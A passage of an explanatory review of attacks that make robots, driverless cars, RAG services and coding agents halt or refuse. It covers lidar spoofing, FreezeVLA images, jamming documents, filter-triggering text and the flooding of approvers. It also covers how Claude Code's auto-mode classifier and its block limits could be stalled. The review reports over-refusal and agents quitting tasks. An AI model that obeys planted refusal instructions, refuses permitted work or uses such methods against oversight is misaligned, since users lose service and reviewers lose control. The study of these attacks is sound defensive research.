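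### Why the faults are hard to fix

Wan and colleagues found only one likely programming mistake, in the case where boxes off the road prevent Apollo from passing a stationary vehicle. The code fails to reset some measurements between objects, so two small boxes can register as one large obstruction to the car's view. A patch could correct this.

The other eight faults come from rules that may prevent collisions elsewhere. In the lane example, the car would get through if the margin were less than about 0.3 metres. But a fixed margin that small would also let it pass close to parked bicycles and other obstacles at full speed.

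Wan and colleagues suggest reducing the margin as the car slows down, because a slower car needs less room. If the margin were small enough, the car could creep between the boxes, and the attack would delay it instead of stopping it permanently. They leave the design for later work, since the right margin also depends on the car's size and the road's condition. Another suggestion is to detect suspicious arrangements of objects, though the car would still need a safe way to proceed afterward.

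Every fault they found in Apollo 5.0 was still present in 6.0, the latest version when they published. Their results apply to those versions, and later ones may use different margins.

### Obstacles that exist only in the sensor data

An attacker can also make a car stop for an object that isn't there. Lidar sensors measure distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and a device that sends false pulses can fake an obstacle. Cao, Xiao and colleagues tested this kind of attack on Apollo in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019). In simulation, a false obstacle kept a car waiting at a traffic light after the light had turned green.

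A smaller safety margin wouldn't help here, because the planner should stop for an obstacle directly ahead. The car would have to detect that the obstacle isn't real, perhaps by comparing the lidar data with a camera image.

Wan and colleagues expect that sensor spoofing could expose more planning faults than real objects can, because it gives the attacker more control over what the planner receives. But spoofing needs special equipment and has to continue for as long as the attacker wants the car stopped, while a cardboard box still works after the attacker leaves.

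### Images that freeze a robot

Planners like those in Apollo follow rules that programmers wrote. Many newer robots instead use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes a camera image and a written instruction and produces movements. The model represents movements as tokens, the kind of unit a language model uses for text. It also has a token that ends a sequence of movements or tells the robot to do nothing.

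In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) altered camera images so that the model would choose this inactive token whatever the instruction. The attacker has the model's parameters and can change the image, but can't see or change the user's instruction.

An image that freezes the robot for one instruction may fail for another. FreezeVLA therefore starts with 20 sample instructions and replaces words with synonyms to find versions that make the robot harder to freeze. It then adjusts the image in small steps until it freezes the robot for as many of these versions as possible, and repeats the process. The synonyms can become absurd. An instruction to put a bowl on a scale, for example, eventually became one to put it on a "see cable car".

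The researchers tested three models on four sets of simulated robot-arm tasks. They altered the input images, changing no pixel value by more than 4/255 of its range. The next table shows the share of altered images that left each model consistently inactive, averaged over the four sets.

| Model | Random noise | Attack built on one instruction | FreezeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 0.0% | 20.1% | 73.3% |
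| OpenVLA | 8.3% | 17.0% | 95.4% |
| π0 | 0.0% | 2.5% | 59.8% |

FreezeVLA averaged 76.2% across the three models. Most of the improvement came from using many instructions. A simpler attack with 20 varied instructions and no synonym search reached 70.1%, 93.4% and 49.1%, so the search made a large difference only for π0.

OpenVLA also froze on 8.3% of images altered only with random noise, and on 16.2% in one set of tasks. A deliberate attack is harder to recognise when the model sometimes freezes without one.

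On SpatialVLA, the attack almost never worked when the alteration was limited to 1/255, but it worked more than 95% of the time on average with a limit of 8/255. A defence that removed very small alterations from the camera image might therefore stop the weaker attacks, though the attacker could respond with larger alterations.

Wang and colleagues argue that freezing a robot is a more stable attack than making it move wrongly. A wrong movement can shift the camera so that the altered image no longer matches the view, while a frozen robot's view stays the same. They add that a frozen robot can look as if it is on standby or has finished its task, so staff may not notice the problem for some time. ConfGuard's forced escalations were easier to notice because each one sent a case to a human planner.

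The success rates are based on the number of images, not on time, so they don't directly test these arguments about how long a freeze would last. All the tests were in simulation, and the attacker needed complete access to the model. A factory robot might also have a timer that alerts someone when an expected movement doesn't happen.

The model in FreezeVLA has learned when to end a movement, and the altered image makes it do so at the wrong time. This attack doesn't target an OOD detector either, and it doesn't require any part of the system to classify the image as unfamiliar.

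### Planning an escape route before the alarm

Some robots have a detector that triggers a fallback when conditions look unfamiliar. A sudden stop can itself be dangerous, for example if a drone loses its vision over a busy road and lands there. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) designed a controller that always keeps a safe fallback available.

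The method builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which a robot plans a short stretch of movement, carries out the first step and then plans again. At every step, the method makes one plan to continue the task and another to reach a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can remain safe without the failed sensor or network. For a drone, this could mean standing on open ground.

Both plans must begin with the same action, so that after taking it the robot can still follow the rest of the escape plan if the alarm sounds. The calculation allows for wind and a set amount of error in the robot's estimate of its position.

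In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. It slowed down on the near side, staying within reach of a landing place there, and crossed only after finding a route that kept the far side within reach. A simpler controller that looked for an escape only after its vision failed came down on the road.

The researchers also simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway. They trained its vision network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. If the monitor raised an alarm, the aircraft braked to a stop. They used 100 runs to set the alarm threshold and another 900 to test it. With a permitted risk of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the stopped runs would otherwise have ended in failure.

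That is a good result in random weather, but the mathematical guarantee covers only missed faults:

chance of missing a fault ≤ δ + 1 / (N + 1) + D

Here δ is a tolerance the designer chooses, and N is the number of faults in the runs used to set the threshold. D measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the conditions at the moment of a fault differ from those in those runs. An attacker who chooses the conditions can push D towards 1, and the formula then guarantees nothing.

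There is no similar limit on false alarms. Sinha and colleagues note that a monitor that always raised an alarm would meet the safety requirement, though it would be useless.

Their controller also can't return to normal operation after an alarm, so an attacker needs to trigger only one to end the journey. If an attack has a 1% chance of triggering the alarm in each camera frame, and the frames are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in 100 frames is 63%.

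### Letting the robot resume

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a later system, AESOP, that can resume its task if the alarm turns out to be harmless. A fast detector compares a description of the scene with records of normal operation. If the scene looks unusual, a slower language model classifies it as dangerous or harmless. Meanwhile the robot usually slows down and keeps several escape plans available.

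In 500 simulated drone scenarios, AESOP always reached the recovery area that the language model chose. An earlier method that ignored the language model's delay did so in 23%, and a planner that started looking for an escape only after the danger was obvious did so in 15%.

The second stage should make forced halts shorter, because a harmless anomaly causes a pause instead of a landing. How much it helps depends on the language model. In a written test about an air taxi, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning chose a fallback for 10% of harmless anomalies and 89% of dangerous ones. If an attacker showed the aircraft ten harmless anomalies and each had an independent 10% chance of causing a fallback, the chance of at least one fallback would be 65%. An attacker who knew which objects the model misjudges would need fewer anomalies to reach the same chance.

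Speed was another problem. The drone simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, but GPT-4 averaged 18.9 seconds when the researchers timed it for their real drone. GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds, but it chose a fallback for 28% of harmless anomalies in the air-taxi test. Newer models would probably answer faster and choose fewer unnecessary fallbacks.

A harmless object that stays in view could also slow the robot repeatedly. In the published algorithm, the fast detector resumes as soon as the language model has cleared an anomaly, but the algorithm doesn't add the cleared object to the records of normal operation. The same object can therefore trigger another check immediately. Recording cleared objects as normal would solve this, but an attacker could then get the system to accept an object before using it in a dangerous way.

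Another weakness is that engineers usually have to choose the fallback locations by hand. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with FORTRESS, a system that uses a vision-language model to find possible landing places during normal flight. It also lists likely dangers in advance, such as fire or people nearby. On a real drone, finding landing places took 5.8 seconds, but planning a route to one after the alarm took 1.3 seconds on average.

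If FORTRESS can't find a safe route to one place, it tries another. This makes a forced landing safer, but the drone still fails to deliver its parcel. An attacker might also make the alternatives look dangerous, leaving the drone with nowhere to land. Ganai and colleagues use "adversary" to mean the worst hazards that the surroundings might contain, not a person trying to trigger the alarm.

The tests of all three systems used random weather, randomly timed anomalies or ordinary hazards. They show that a robot can respond safely to an alarm, but they don't measure how often an attacker could cause one. To find out, researchers could attack AESOP's fast detector with methods like those in the classifier experiments and record how long the robot takes to resume.

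### What a simulator leaves out

The most important omission from the PlanFuzz simulations is remote assistance, in which staff remotely answer a driverless car's requests for help. The simulated car waited 30 minutes for boxes that nobody was going to move. A real robotaxi could ask for help, and a staff member who saw an empty lane might tell it to continue. The car would then be stopped only until it got an answer, not permanently. A passenger or passer-by could also move the boxes.

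Remote help doesn't always work. Wan and colleagues describe a video of a Waymo car that got stuck near traffic cones, called for remote help twice and ended up in a worse position. A roadside team eventually had to come, and the trip took more than ten minutes longer. Staff can help only if the software lets them override the rule that stopped the car.

If they can, a single pair of boxes does little harm to the whole service. Suppose 12 robotaxis an hour use the road, and each needs a minute of help. That adds 0.2 cases a minute, while the ten reviewers in the earlier example could handle 4 extra cases a minute. An attacker would need at least 21 such sites, or 42 boxes, to create a growing backlog. Staff could reduce the load by sending later cars along another road after the first one stopped.

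## Experiments on language models that refuse or report too little information

A language model that abstains gives the user a reply without an answer, rather than stopping as a robot or driverless car does. In a service built on a language model, the model itself may reply that it lacks the information or should not answer, or a separate safety filter may block the request. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) reports a case of filter blocking that involved no attacker. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to say where *Sex and the City* takes place because the question triggered its filter for sexually explicit content.

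### One planted document for each question

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection for the documents closest in meaning to a user's question. It then gives the question and these documents to a language model, which uses them to write an answer.

Strangers can often add text to the collection, such as reviews, wiki pages and customer feedback. Shafran and colleagues studied how someone could add text that makes the model refuse, an attack they call jamming. For example, a business owner might want to keep bad reviews out of an AI summary, or a person with a criminal record might want to block questions about it.

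The attacker can add one document, edit it repeatedly and send the service any number of questions. The attacker knows the exact wording of the question to be blocked, but doesn't know which model the service uses and can't remove other people's documents.

The planted document starts with a copy of that question, which put it among the five retrieved documents more than 97% of the time. The rest of the document has to make the model refuse even though the other four documents are genuine. In the main method, a program starts with meaningless text and changes it piece by piece. It tries 32 replacements in each round and keeps the one that brings the service's reply closest in meaning to a chosen refusal. This took 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 queries for each blocked question.

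The researchers tested six open models on 100 questions from each of two datasets, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. They counted a question as jammed if the service answered it before the attack but not after. The next table gives the range for each model across both datasets, two search methods and three kinds of refusal.

| Model | Questions jammed |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58–72% |
| Llama-2-13B | 51–60% |
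| Llama-3.1-8B | 44–73% |
| Vicuna-7B | 41–54% |
| Vicuna-13B | 31–50% |
| Mistral-7B | 28–45% |

They also tried planting a plain instruction to ignore the other documents and refuse, which succeeded between 5% and 90% of the time. This method works only if the model follows instructions it finds in documents, and developers have been trying to prevent that.

A document optimised against one of the six models rarely worked on another, jamming at most 19% of questions. On eight larger models, including versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, the highest rate was 13%. Optimising directly against the target model worked better in a small test with ten questions per model, jamming one question on GPT-4o and three each on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. With so few questions, the difference between the models means little.

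The search never retrieved a planted document for any question other than its target. An attacker therefore needs a separate document for every question, and users who ask other questions are unaffected. But a planted document can keep blocking the answer to its target question for every user until someone removes it, without further work by the attacker.

### Safety scores and forced refusals

Shafran and colleagues compared their results with scores from DecodingTrust, a benchmark that tests models on toxicity, privacy, resistance to small changes in wording and other matters. Of the 7B models compared, Llama-2-7B had the best overall score and was the easiest to jam. They suggest that models score higher partly by refusing when an answer might be harmful, and that jamming exploits this tendency.

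Their detailed results somewhat support this explanation. Llama-2-7B was usually easier to jam when the attacker aimed for a refusal citing harm than for one citing missing information. The reverse was usually true for Mistral-7B. The differences were mostly around ten percentage points, so some may be due to chance.

The comparison with DecodingTrust covers only three models, and the Mistral model on the benchmark was a modified version of the one attacked in the experiments. Llama-2-7B also ranked at or near the top for safety on SALAD-Bench and ALERT, but on some SafetyBench tests it scored as less safe than models that were harder to jam.

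Newer experiments have not repeated the comparison with safety scores, but they suggest that a cautious model is not necessarily easy to jam. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models against planted documents, some meant to cause refusals and others wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude was much more resistant than the rest, though its advantage was clearest against wrong answers.

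### What stops the original attack

The optimised documents are easy to recognise because they are mostly gibberish. Shafran and colleagues found that a filter could separate them from ordinary documents almost perfectly using perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Perplexity averaged 291 for the planted documents and 16 for ordinary ones.

Rewording each question before the search also reduced the jamming rate, to between 2% and 16%. But rewording can change a question's meaning. One question about the Hindu festival of Holi was reworded into Hindi, and Llama-2-7B replied with an explanation of Passover. Even without an attack, rewording caused the service to stop answering 5% to 14% of questions, depending on the model, though it made some others answerable.

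The researchers also tested two ways of training a model to ignore commands in documents, StruQ and SecAlign. StruQ worked against planted instructions but made the optimised attack more successful in eight of nine comparisons. SecAlign cut the optimised attack's success rate to between 5% and 20%. These tests used only 20 questions.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues repeated the jamming attacks on GPT-4o-mini, using 100 questions from each of five datasets. The optimised method succeeded on 35% to 80% of questions, compared with 30% in the earlier small test. These rates probably overstate how often a single planted document would succeed. The benchmark allows several per question, and its retrieval scores imply that there were five, enough to fill every place in the search results.

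Adding more documents with correct answers to the collection cut the attack's success rate to 3% or less on every dataset, because the planted documents rarely reached the top five. An attacker would therefore find it hard to block a question that many good sources answer, but much easier to block one with few sources, such as a question about a small firm with two reviews.

Defences that change how the model uses retrieved documents also did well. On Natural Questions, the optimised attack succeeded 59% of the time without a defence and never with InstructRAG, AstuteRAG or TrustRAG. With these defences, the service answered 76% to 82% of the questions correctly, up from 29%. But the attack still succeeded 63% of the time with a perplexity filter and 55% with rewording, although both had worked well in the earlier study. How well a perplexity filter works depends on its threshold, so a large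 difference in average perplexity doesn't guarantee that it will work in practice.

### Invented risks that work on many models

More recent attacks can work with readable text that contains no commands. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted documents that describe an invented risk in answering the question. For example, a document might mention a court order protecting the details the user asked for. The model then refuses because answering seems harmful or illegal.

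The attacker develops the document on a private copy of a RAG system, using any model they have access to. They never need to query the target, so the operator has no burst of suspicious queries to notice. Developing the document took an average of nine model calls per question, compared with 3,913 for the older optimised method.

The researchers tested nine models with 200 questions from each of three datasets. The next table shows the share of questions blocked on GPT-5.2. "Screened" means that a small model from Meta checked new documents for hidden instructions before they entered the collection.

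| Dataset | Older method | Older method, screened | Invented risk | Invented risk, screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 21.5% | 5.0% | 76.3% | 73.1% |
| MS MARCO | 19.5% | 4.6% | 68.5% | 67.8% |
| HotpotQA | 25.2% | 6.5% | 94.5% | 76.0% |

Without screening, invented risks blocked between 46.0% and 94.5% of questions across all nine models. This kind of attack no longer shows the low rates of transfer between models seen in 2024. Documents developed against Llama-3-8B, a small open model, blocked 83.3% of the Natural Questions set on GPT-5.2.

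Li and colleagues attribute this to companies training their models to refuse for similar reasons. The models also tended to refuse the same questions. Given one question that a particular model refused and one that it didn't, the refused question could be identified from the results for other companies' models about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

The same planted documents can block models from different companies, which weakens the fallback of passing refused questions to another company's model. On Natural Questions, they blocked 76.3% of questions on GPT-5.2 and 64.4% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If these refusals were independent, the two models would both refuse the same 49% of questions. The true figure is probably higher because refusals tend to coincide.

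The tested defences gave little reliable protection. Rewording reduced the rate on MS MARCO from 68.5% to 43.8% but made almost no difference on the other two datasets. A fake-news classifier reduced the rate to 53.7% on Natural Questions but hardly helped on MS MARCO. A second check on each refusal changed almost nothing, because the planted document gives a plausible reason to refuse. The researchers didn't test InstructRAG, AstuteRAG or TrustRAG, the most successful defences in the 2025 benchmark, so it is unclear whether they would work against invented risks.

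OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.2, and none of these experiments covers them.

### Answers that say too little

A model can also fail to answer without refusing. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) planted documents claiming, for example, that sources disagree or that the matter is too complex to settle. When asked about the origin of the song "Hotel California", a model under this attack discusses the song at length but cites invented disagreements and never gives a definite answer.

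A language model scored the usefulness of each reply from 1 to 5. The researchers used only questions whose replies had scored at least 4 before the attack. They counted a score from 2.0 to 3.5 as a "soft failure" and anything lower as an outright refusal. On three older open models, the attack caused soft failures on 80% to 98% of questions and outright refusals on at most 14%. Four graduate students who rated a sample of the replies largely agreed with the automatic scores.

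Documents written for Llama-2-7B also worked unchanged on commercial models, causing soft failures on 67% of questions with GPT-4.1 mini, 71% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A soft failure can still contain the correct answer. One reply that scored 2.8 included the right place name among invented alternatives, and a careful reader might have found it. These rates are therefore not directly comparable with the refusal rates in the other studies.

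Soft failures are harder for an operator to count than refusals. A standard refusal classifier flagged almost none of these replies. A perplexity filter did no better, because the planted documents read like ordinary text. In the financial dataset, they were even more predictable than the genuine documents.

### Setting off the safety filter

An attacker may be able to block many questions by targeting the safety filter. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether a short piece of added text could make a filter mistake harmless requests for dangerous ones. In their scenario, the text goes into a prompt template that the user's software adds to every request. An attacker might insert the text by exploiting a flaw in that software, or persuade the user to download a template that already contains it.

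An attacker with this much access could often shut the program down, but that would be more obvious. With this attack, the user sees only that the service keeps refusing. The added text was typically a few odd words, about 30 to 40 characters long.

The researchers tested three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's open safety filter. They also tested Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which had no separate filter and refused requests themselves. The harmless requests included general questions, programming tasks and maths problems. The next table shows the share of these requests each system blocked.

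| System | Attacker can see the parameters | Text at the end of the request | Text at a random point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Yes | 96.3% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Yes | 97.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Yes | 98.8% | 83.5% |
| Vicuna | Yes | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | No | 85.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | No | 15.5% | 12.0% |

Each new version of Llama Guard was easier to trigger than the last. Short requests were also easier to block than long ones, presumably because the added text made up more of the filter's input. Text developed on Llama Guard 3 caused Llama Guard 2, a closely related model, to block 65.8% of requests, but caused GPT-4o to block only 0.7%.

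The attacker could also tamper with a model's training, as in the certifier backdoor. After training on 20 examples, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of harmless requests that contained a polite, ordinary-looking sentence. GPT-4o refused only 12.5%. Zhang, Xiong and Mao attributed GPT-4o's greater resistance to better reasoning, but they didn't test this.

The researchers tried two defences, one that makes random changes to each request and another that adds protective text. Both made the attack less successful but badly damaged the filter, which then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones even without an attack. The researchers recommend ordinary protection against hacking and phishing, and a manual check of the software when many requests fail. The check should work well because deleting the attacker's text restores the service.

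These filters date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures don't show how easily an attacker could set off a current one.

### Whether these refusals are a response to novelty

None of these attacks relies on an OOD detector. The jammed questions are ordinary ones that the service had answered before. The planted text in the original attack is unusual, but the program chose it because it produced refusals, not because it was unfamiliar, so random gibberish of the same length might have no effect.

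In this case, detecting unfamiliar text can even improve availability. A perplexity filter, which is a kind of OOD detector, discards the strange document, and the service answers from the other four. The filter would force a halt only if engineers made the whole service stop whenever one document looked odd.

A planted document that describes an invented risk makes the model refuse because it resembles a familiar legal or safety problem, much as a traffic cone makes a robotaxi stop. Safety filters also respond to apparent danger. When Zhang, Xiong and Mao barred a list of toxic words from the added text, they generally needed longer text to trigger the filters, and the attack on the first Llama Guard succeeded less often.

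Soft failures most closely resemble abstention under uncertainty. If reliable sources disagreed, a cautious answer would be right, and Chow's rule would favour abstaining if a wrong answer were harmful enough. The model errs because it treats the planted document as reliable. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues made sure that this document never displaced a genuine one from the search results, so the model still had the information it needed to answer.

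The experiments therefore provide strong evidence that attackers can provoke refusals, but almost none that unfamiliar input alone provokes them. To test the effect of unfamiliar input alone, researchers could add unfamiliar but harmless documents to a collection, without optimising them, and measure how much more often the model refuses.

### Why users may not notice

A user can check a wrong answer against another source, but a refusal contains no factual claim to check, as Shafran and colleagues point out. They add that language models refuse so often that another refusal seems normal. If a service says that it has no information about complaints against a company, the user may conclude that there aren't any. Someone who already knew about the complaints would notice the problem, but would have little reason to ask.

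Refusals can be hard to identify automatically, even for researchers who know about the attack. One test question was how many seasons of the television series *Goliath* were on Amazon. The jammed reply explained at length that the documents didn't give the number. A standard measure of meaning scored this reply 0.78 for similarity to the correct answer but only 0.34 for similarity to the refusal the attacker had aimed for, because the reply kept mentioning the series. The researchers had to use another language model to judge whether each reply answered its question.

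The operator of a RAG service can't rely on a sudden rise in refusals to detect an attack either. A service that receives 10,000 questions a day and normally refuses 5% of them makes 500 refusals. Blocking one question that ten people ask would raise the total to 510, well within ordinary variation. An attack through a prompt template is easier for the user to notice, because almost every request fails, but the operator may see only one customer with a problem.

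A more targeted check is to rerun a refused question with each retrieved document left out in turn. If the model answers when one document is missing, that document caused the refusal. With five documents, this takes five extra runs, which is practical if refusals are rare. But an accurate document about a real court order or danger would produce the same pattern. Someone would still have to decide whether to believe the document, and an attacker who planted enough documents that cause refusals could give that person more cases than they can review.

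## AI agents that pause for a human: stop rules, approvals and overloaded reviewers

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to do things like run commands, edit files or send messages. Its mistakes can delete data or leak passwords, so developers often have it stop and ask a person before doing anything risky. Agents also read web pages and files written by strangers. If a stranger's text leads an agent to attempt something that looks risky, the agent may stop.

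### When a coding agent stops

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the current documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, gives detailed rules for when the agent stops. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, a second AI model called the classifier reviews actions in the user's place. It blocks those that go beyond the user's request, affect systems it doesn't recognise, or seem to come from hostile text the agent has read.

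An agent may also stop to ask what the user wants. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes a balance between pausing too often and too rarely, because an agent that stops at every question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful. Auto mode encourages Claude Code to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions rely on them.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another way. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and asks the user. Users can't change these limits.

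The next table compares interactive sessions with runs that have no way to ask anyone, such as a job scheduled overnight.

| Event | Interactive session | Run with nobody to ask |
|---|---|---|
| An action needs approval in Manual mode | Waits for an answer | Denies the action |
| The classifier blocks one action | Agent tries another way | Agent tries another way |
| Three blocks in a row, or 20 in total | Pauses and asks | Denies the action and continues |
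| Command to delete a critical directory in auto mode | Asks, then denies after two minutes without an answer | Denies the action |

The third rule used to be stricter. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explained that a run with no human to ask ended when it reached either limit, so an attacker who caused three blocks in a row could end an overnight job. The job now continues, though it may still fail if it needed one of the blocked actions.

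Similarly, the Auto-review mode in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, leaves final approval of borderline actions to a separate reviewer agent, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*.

### What a hostile web page could do

Suppose a developer starts Claude Code in auto mode and asks it to install a program, using whatever instructions it finds online. An attacker has published a setup guide in which every step breaks one of the classifier's rules. According to the documentation, the following could happen:

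1. The agent fetches the guide. Auto mode allows read-only web requests by default.
2. A separate probe scans the page. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning. The attack fails if the agent then ignores the guide.
3. If the agent follows the guide, it tries to download a script and run it immediately. The classifier blocks this. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the page, so the attacker can't address it directly.
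4. The agent looks for another way. The guide suggests a command that turns off a security check, and then another forbidden command. After the third block in a row, auto mode pauses.
5. Claude Code asks the developer whether to go ahead. A developer at the keyboard can answer in seconds, but if they have gone to lunch, the work waits.

The documentation gives no time limit for this last prompt. Getting three blocks in a row may be hard, because one permitted action between them presumably restarts the count. The limit of 20 suits a patient attacker better, since blocks add up over the whole session and can come from many pages. Reaching that limit resets the total, so the attacker would need another 20 blocks to reach it again.

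This sequence comes from documentation, not an experiment. The closest test appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to plant hostile instructions where agents would read them, in 72 scenarios with ten attempts each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the test counted an attack as successful only if it led to an irreversible, harmful action, such as leaking data, so an attack that merely paused the agent would have counted as a failure.

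For deletions, the documentation does describe a limit on how long an attacker could stall an unattended session. If nobody answers the prompt within two minutes, Claude Code denies the command and the agent continues. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further deletions of this kind immediately, until the user sends a new message. An attacker who kept provoking these prompts could therefore stall the session for six minutes at most. These automatic denials also block deletions the user wanted.

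Another rule could let an attacker stop the agent from acting without a human being asked. When a separate safety check refuses the classifier's own request for a decision, Claude Code blocks the action without the usual notification, and the block counts towards neither limit. Text on a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly, but an agent might copy some of it into a command. It is an open question whether an attacker could exploit this.

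The limits also have to allow for classifier errors. In Anthropic's March tests on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If these errors were independent, a session of 200 harmless actions would have a 55% chance of at least one, so stopping at the first block would interrupt a lot of ordinary work. Reaching 20 wrong blocks would take about 5,000 actions on average. According to the documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, so the errors probably cluster, and a pause is weak evidence of an attack.

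### How often people say yes

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study, looked at how people use Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. The agent therefore caused more than twice as many pauses as its users. These figures don't show how long the pauses lasted or how many were necessary.

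The study also found that new users let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that they watched the work and stepped in when needed instead of approving every step. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so part of the increase may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences.

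Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most prompts are for harmless commands. To test whether they are, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the researchers were measuring.

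Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Anthropic also used the study to support its decision to make auto mode the default. But these two problems can't easily explain a gap as large as that between 13.6% and 89%.

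People may defer to an agent even on questions within their own expertise. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked on a statistical problem with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went along with it 86% of the time. The options were reasonable, so agreeing was not necessarily a mistake, but such a high rate for randomly chosen options suggests that many analysts left the decision to the agent.

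### Flooding the person who approves

Attackers were overloading reviewers long before AI agents existed. In 2001, a program called Stick sent network traffic designed to match the attack patterns that intrusion detection systems looked for. The resulting flood of false alarms could hide a real attack or overload the detection software. In 2022, an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, and the contractor eventually accepted one.

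*Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* (2025), published by the software security organisation OWASP, includes overwhelming an agent's human supervisors in its list of threats. The listing shows that experts consider the attack plausible, but it is not evidence that anyone has carried it out against an agent.

A flood of approval requests can reduce availability by taking up the reviewer's time, or weaken integrity by making the reviewer hurry. Suppose an agent asks a developer for approval 20 times an hour, and the developer spends 30 seconds on each request, or ten minutes in all. An attacker then raises the number to 120 an hour. If the developer checks each request as carefully as before, the checks take the whole hour and other work stops. If the developer still spends only ten minutes on them, each request gets five seconds, and a dangerous one is more likely to get through.

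The August study suggests that the second outcome is more likely for permission prompts, and that an attacker who wants approval for one dangerous command gains little from a flood. About 83% of dangerous commands already got through early in a session, rising to 95% after 50 prompts. However, the testers were not being flooded, and their prompts were the ordinary ones for their task. A sudden burst of strange requests might make people suspicious instead of tired.

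An attacker who only wants to stop the work also gains little if people approve every request within seconds. Reviewers who have to read each case and record a decision can't easily work that fast, so their backlog would grow as it did for the ten reviewers in the earlier example.

Some users avoid the requests by switching off the checks. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. Barreno and colleagues had wondered whether attackers could cause this, but many users did it because ordinary prompts were a nuisance.

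An automated reviewer doesn't get tired when flooded with requests, but it still makes mistakes. In March, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's instructions, though later versions may do better. Reviewing each action also takes computing time, so an attacker who makes an agent attempt many actions can still add delay and cost. Automated review may leave people with few enough requests to consider each one properly, but the August study didn't measure how carefully people answer when auto mode falls back to them.

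### Letting an agent quit when it is unsure

An agent can also judge for itself when to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 language models in 144 scenarios. Another language model simulated the tools, which included bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The user's instructions were harmless but left out something important. In one example, the user wants the agent to send all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

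The researchers compared three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention quitting. The second allowed the agent to quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm from any available action, or if it needed more information to act safely. Under these strict instructions, the agent was not supposed to quit if it had a clearly safe alternative or could safely find out more.

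A language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. On average, the strict instructions raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Simply telling agents that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. In the Bitcoin example, an agent with that option noticed the two addresses but sent the money to the first one.

The next table shows what the strict instructions did to four of the models.

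| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 → 0.40 | 0.76 → 0.85 | 8% |

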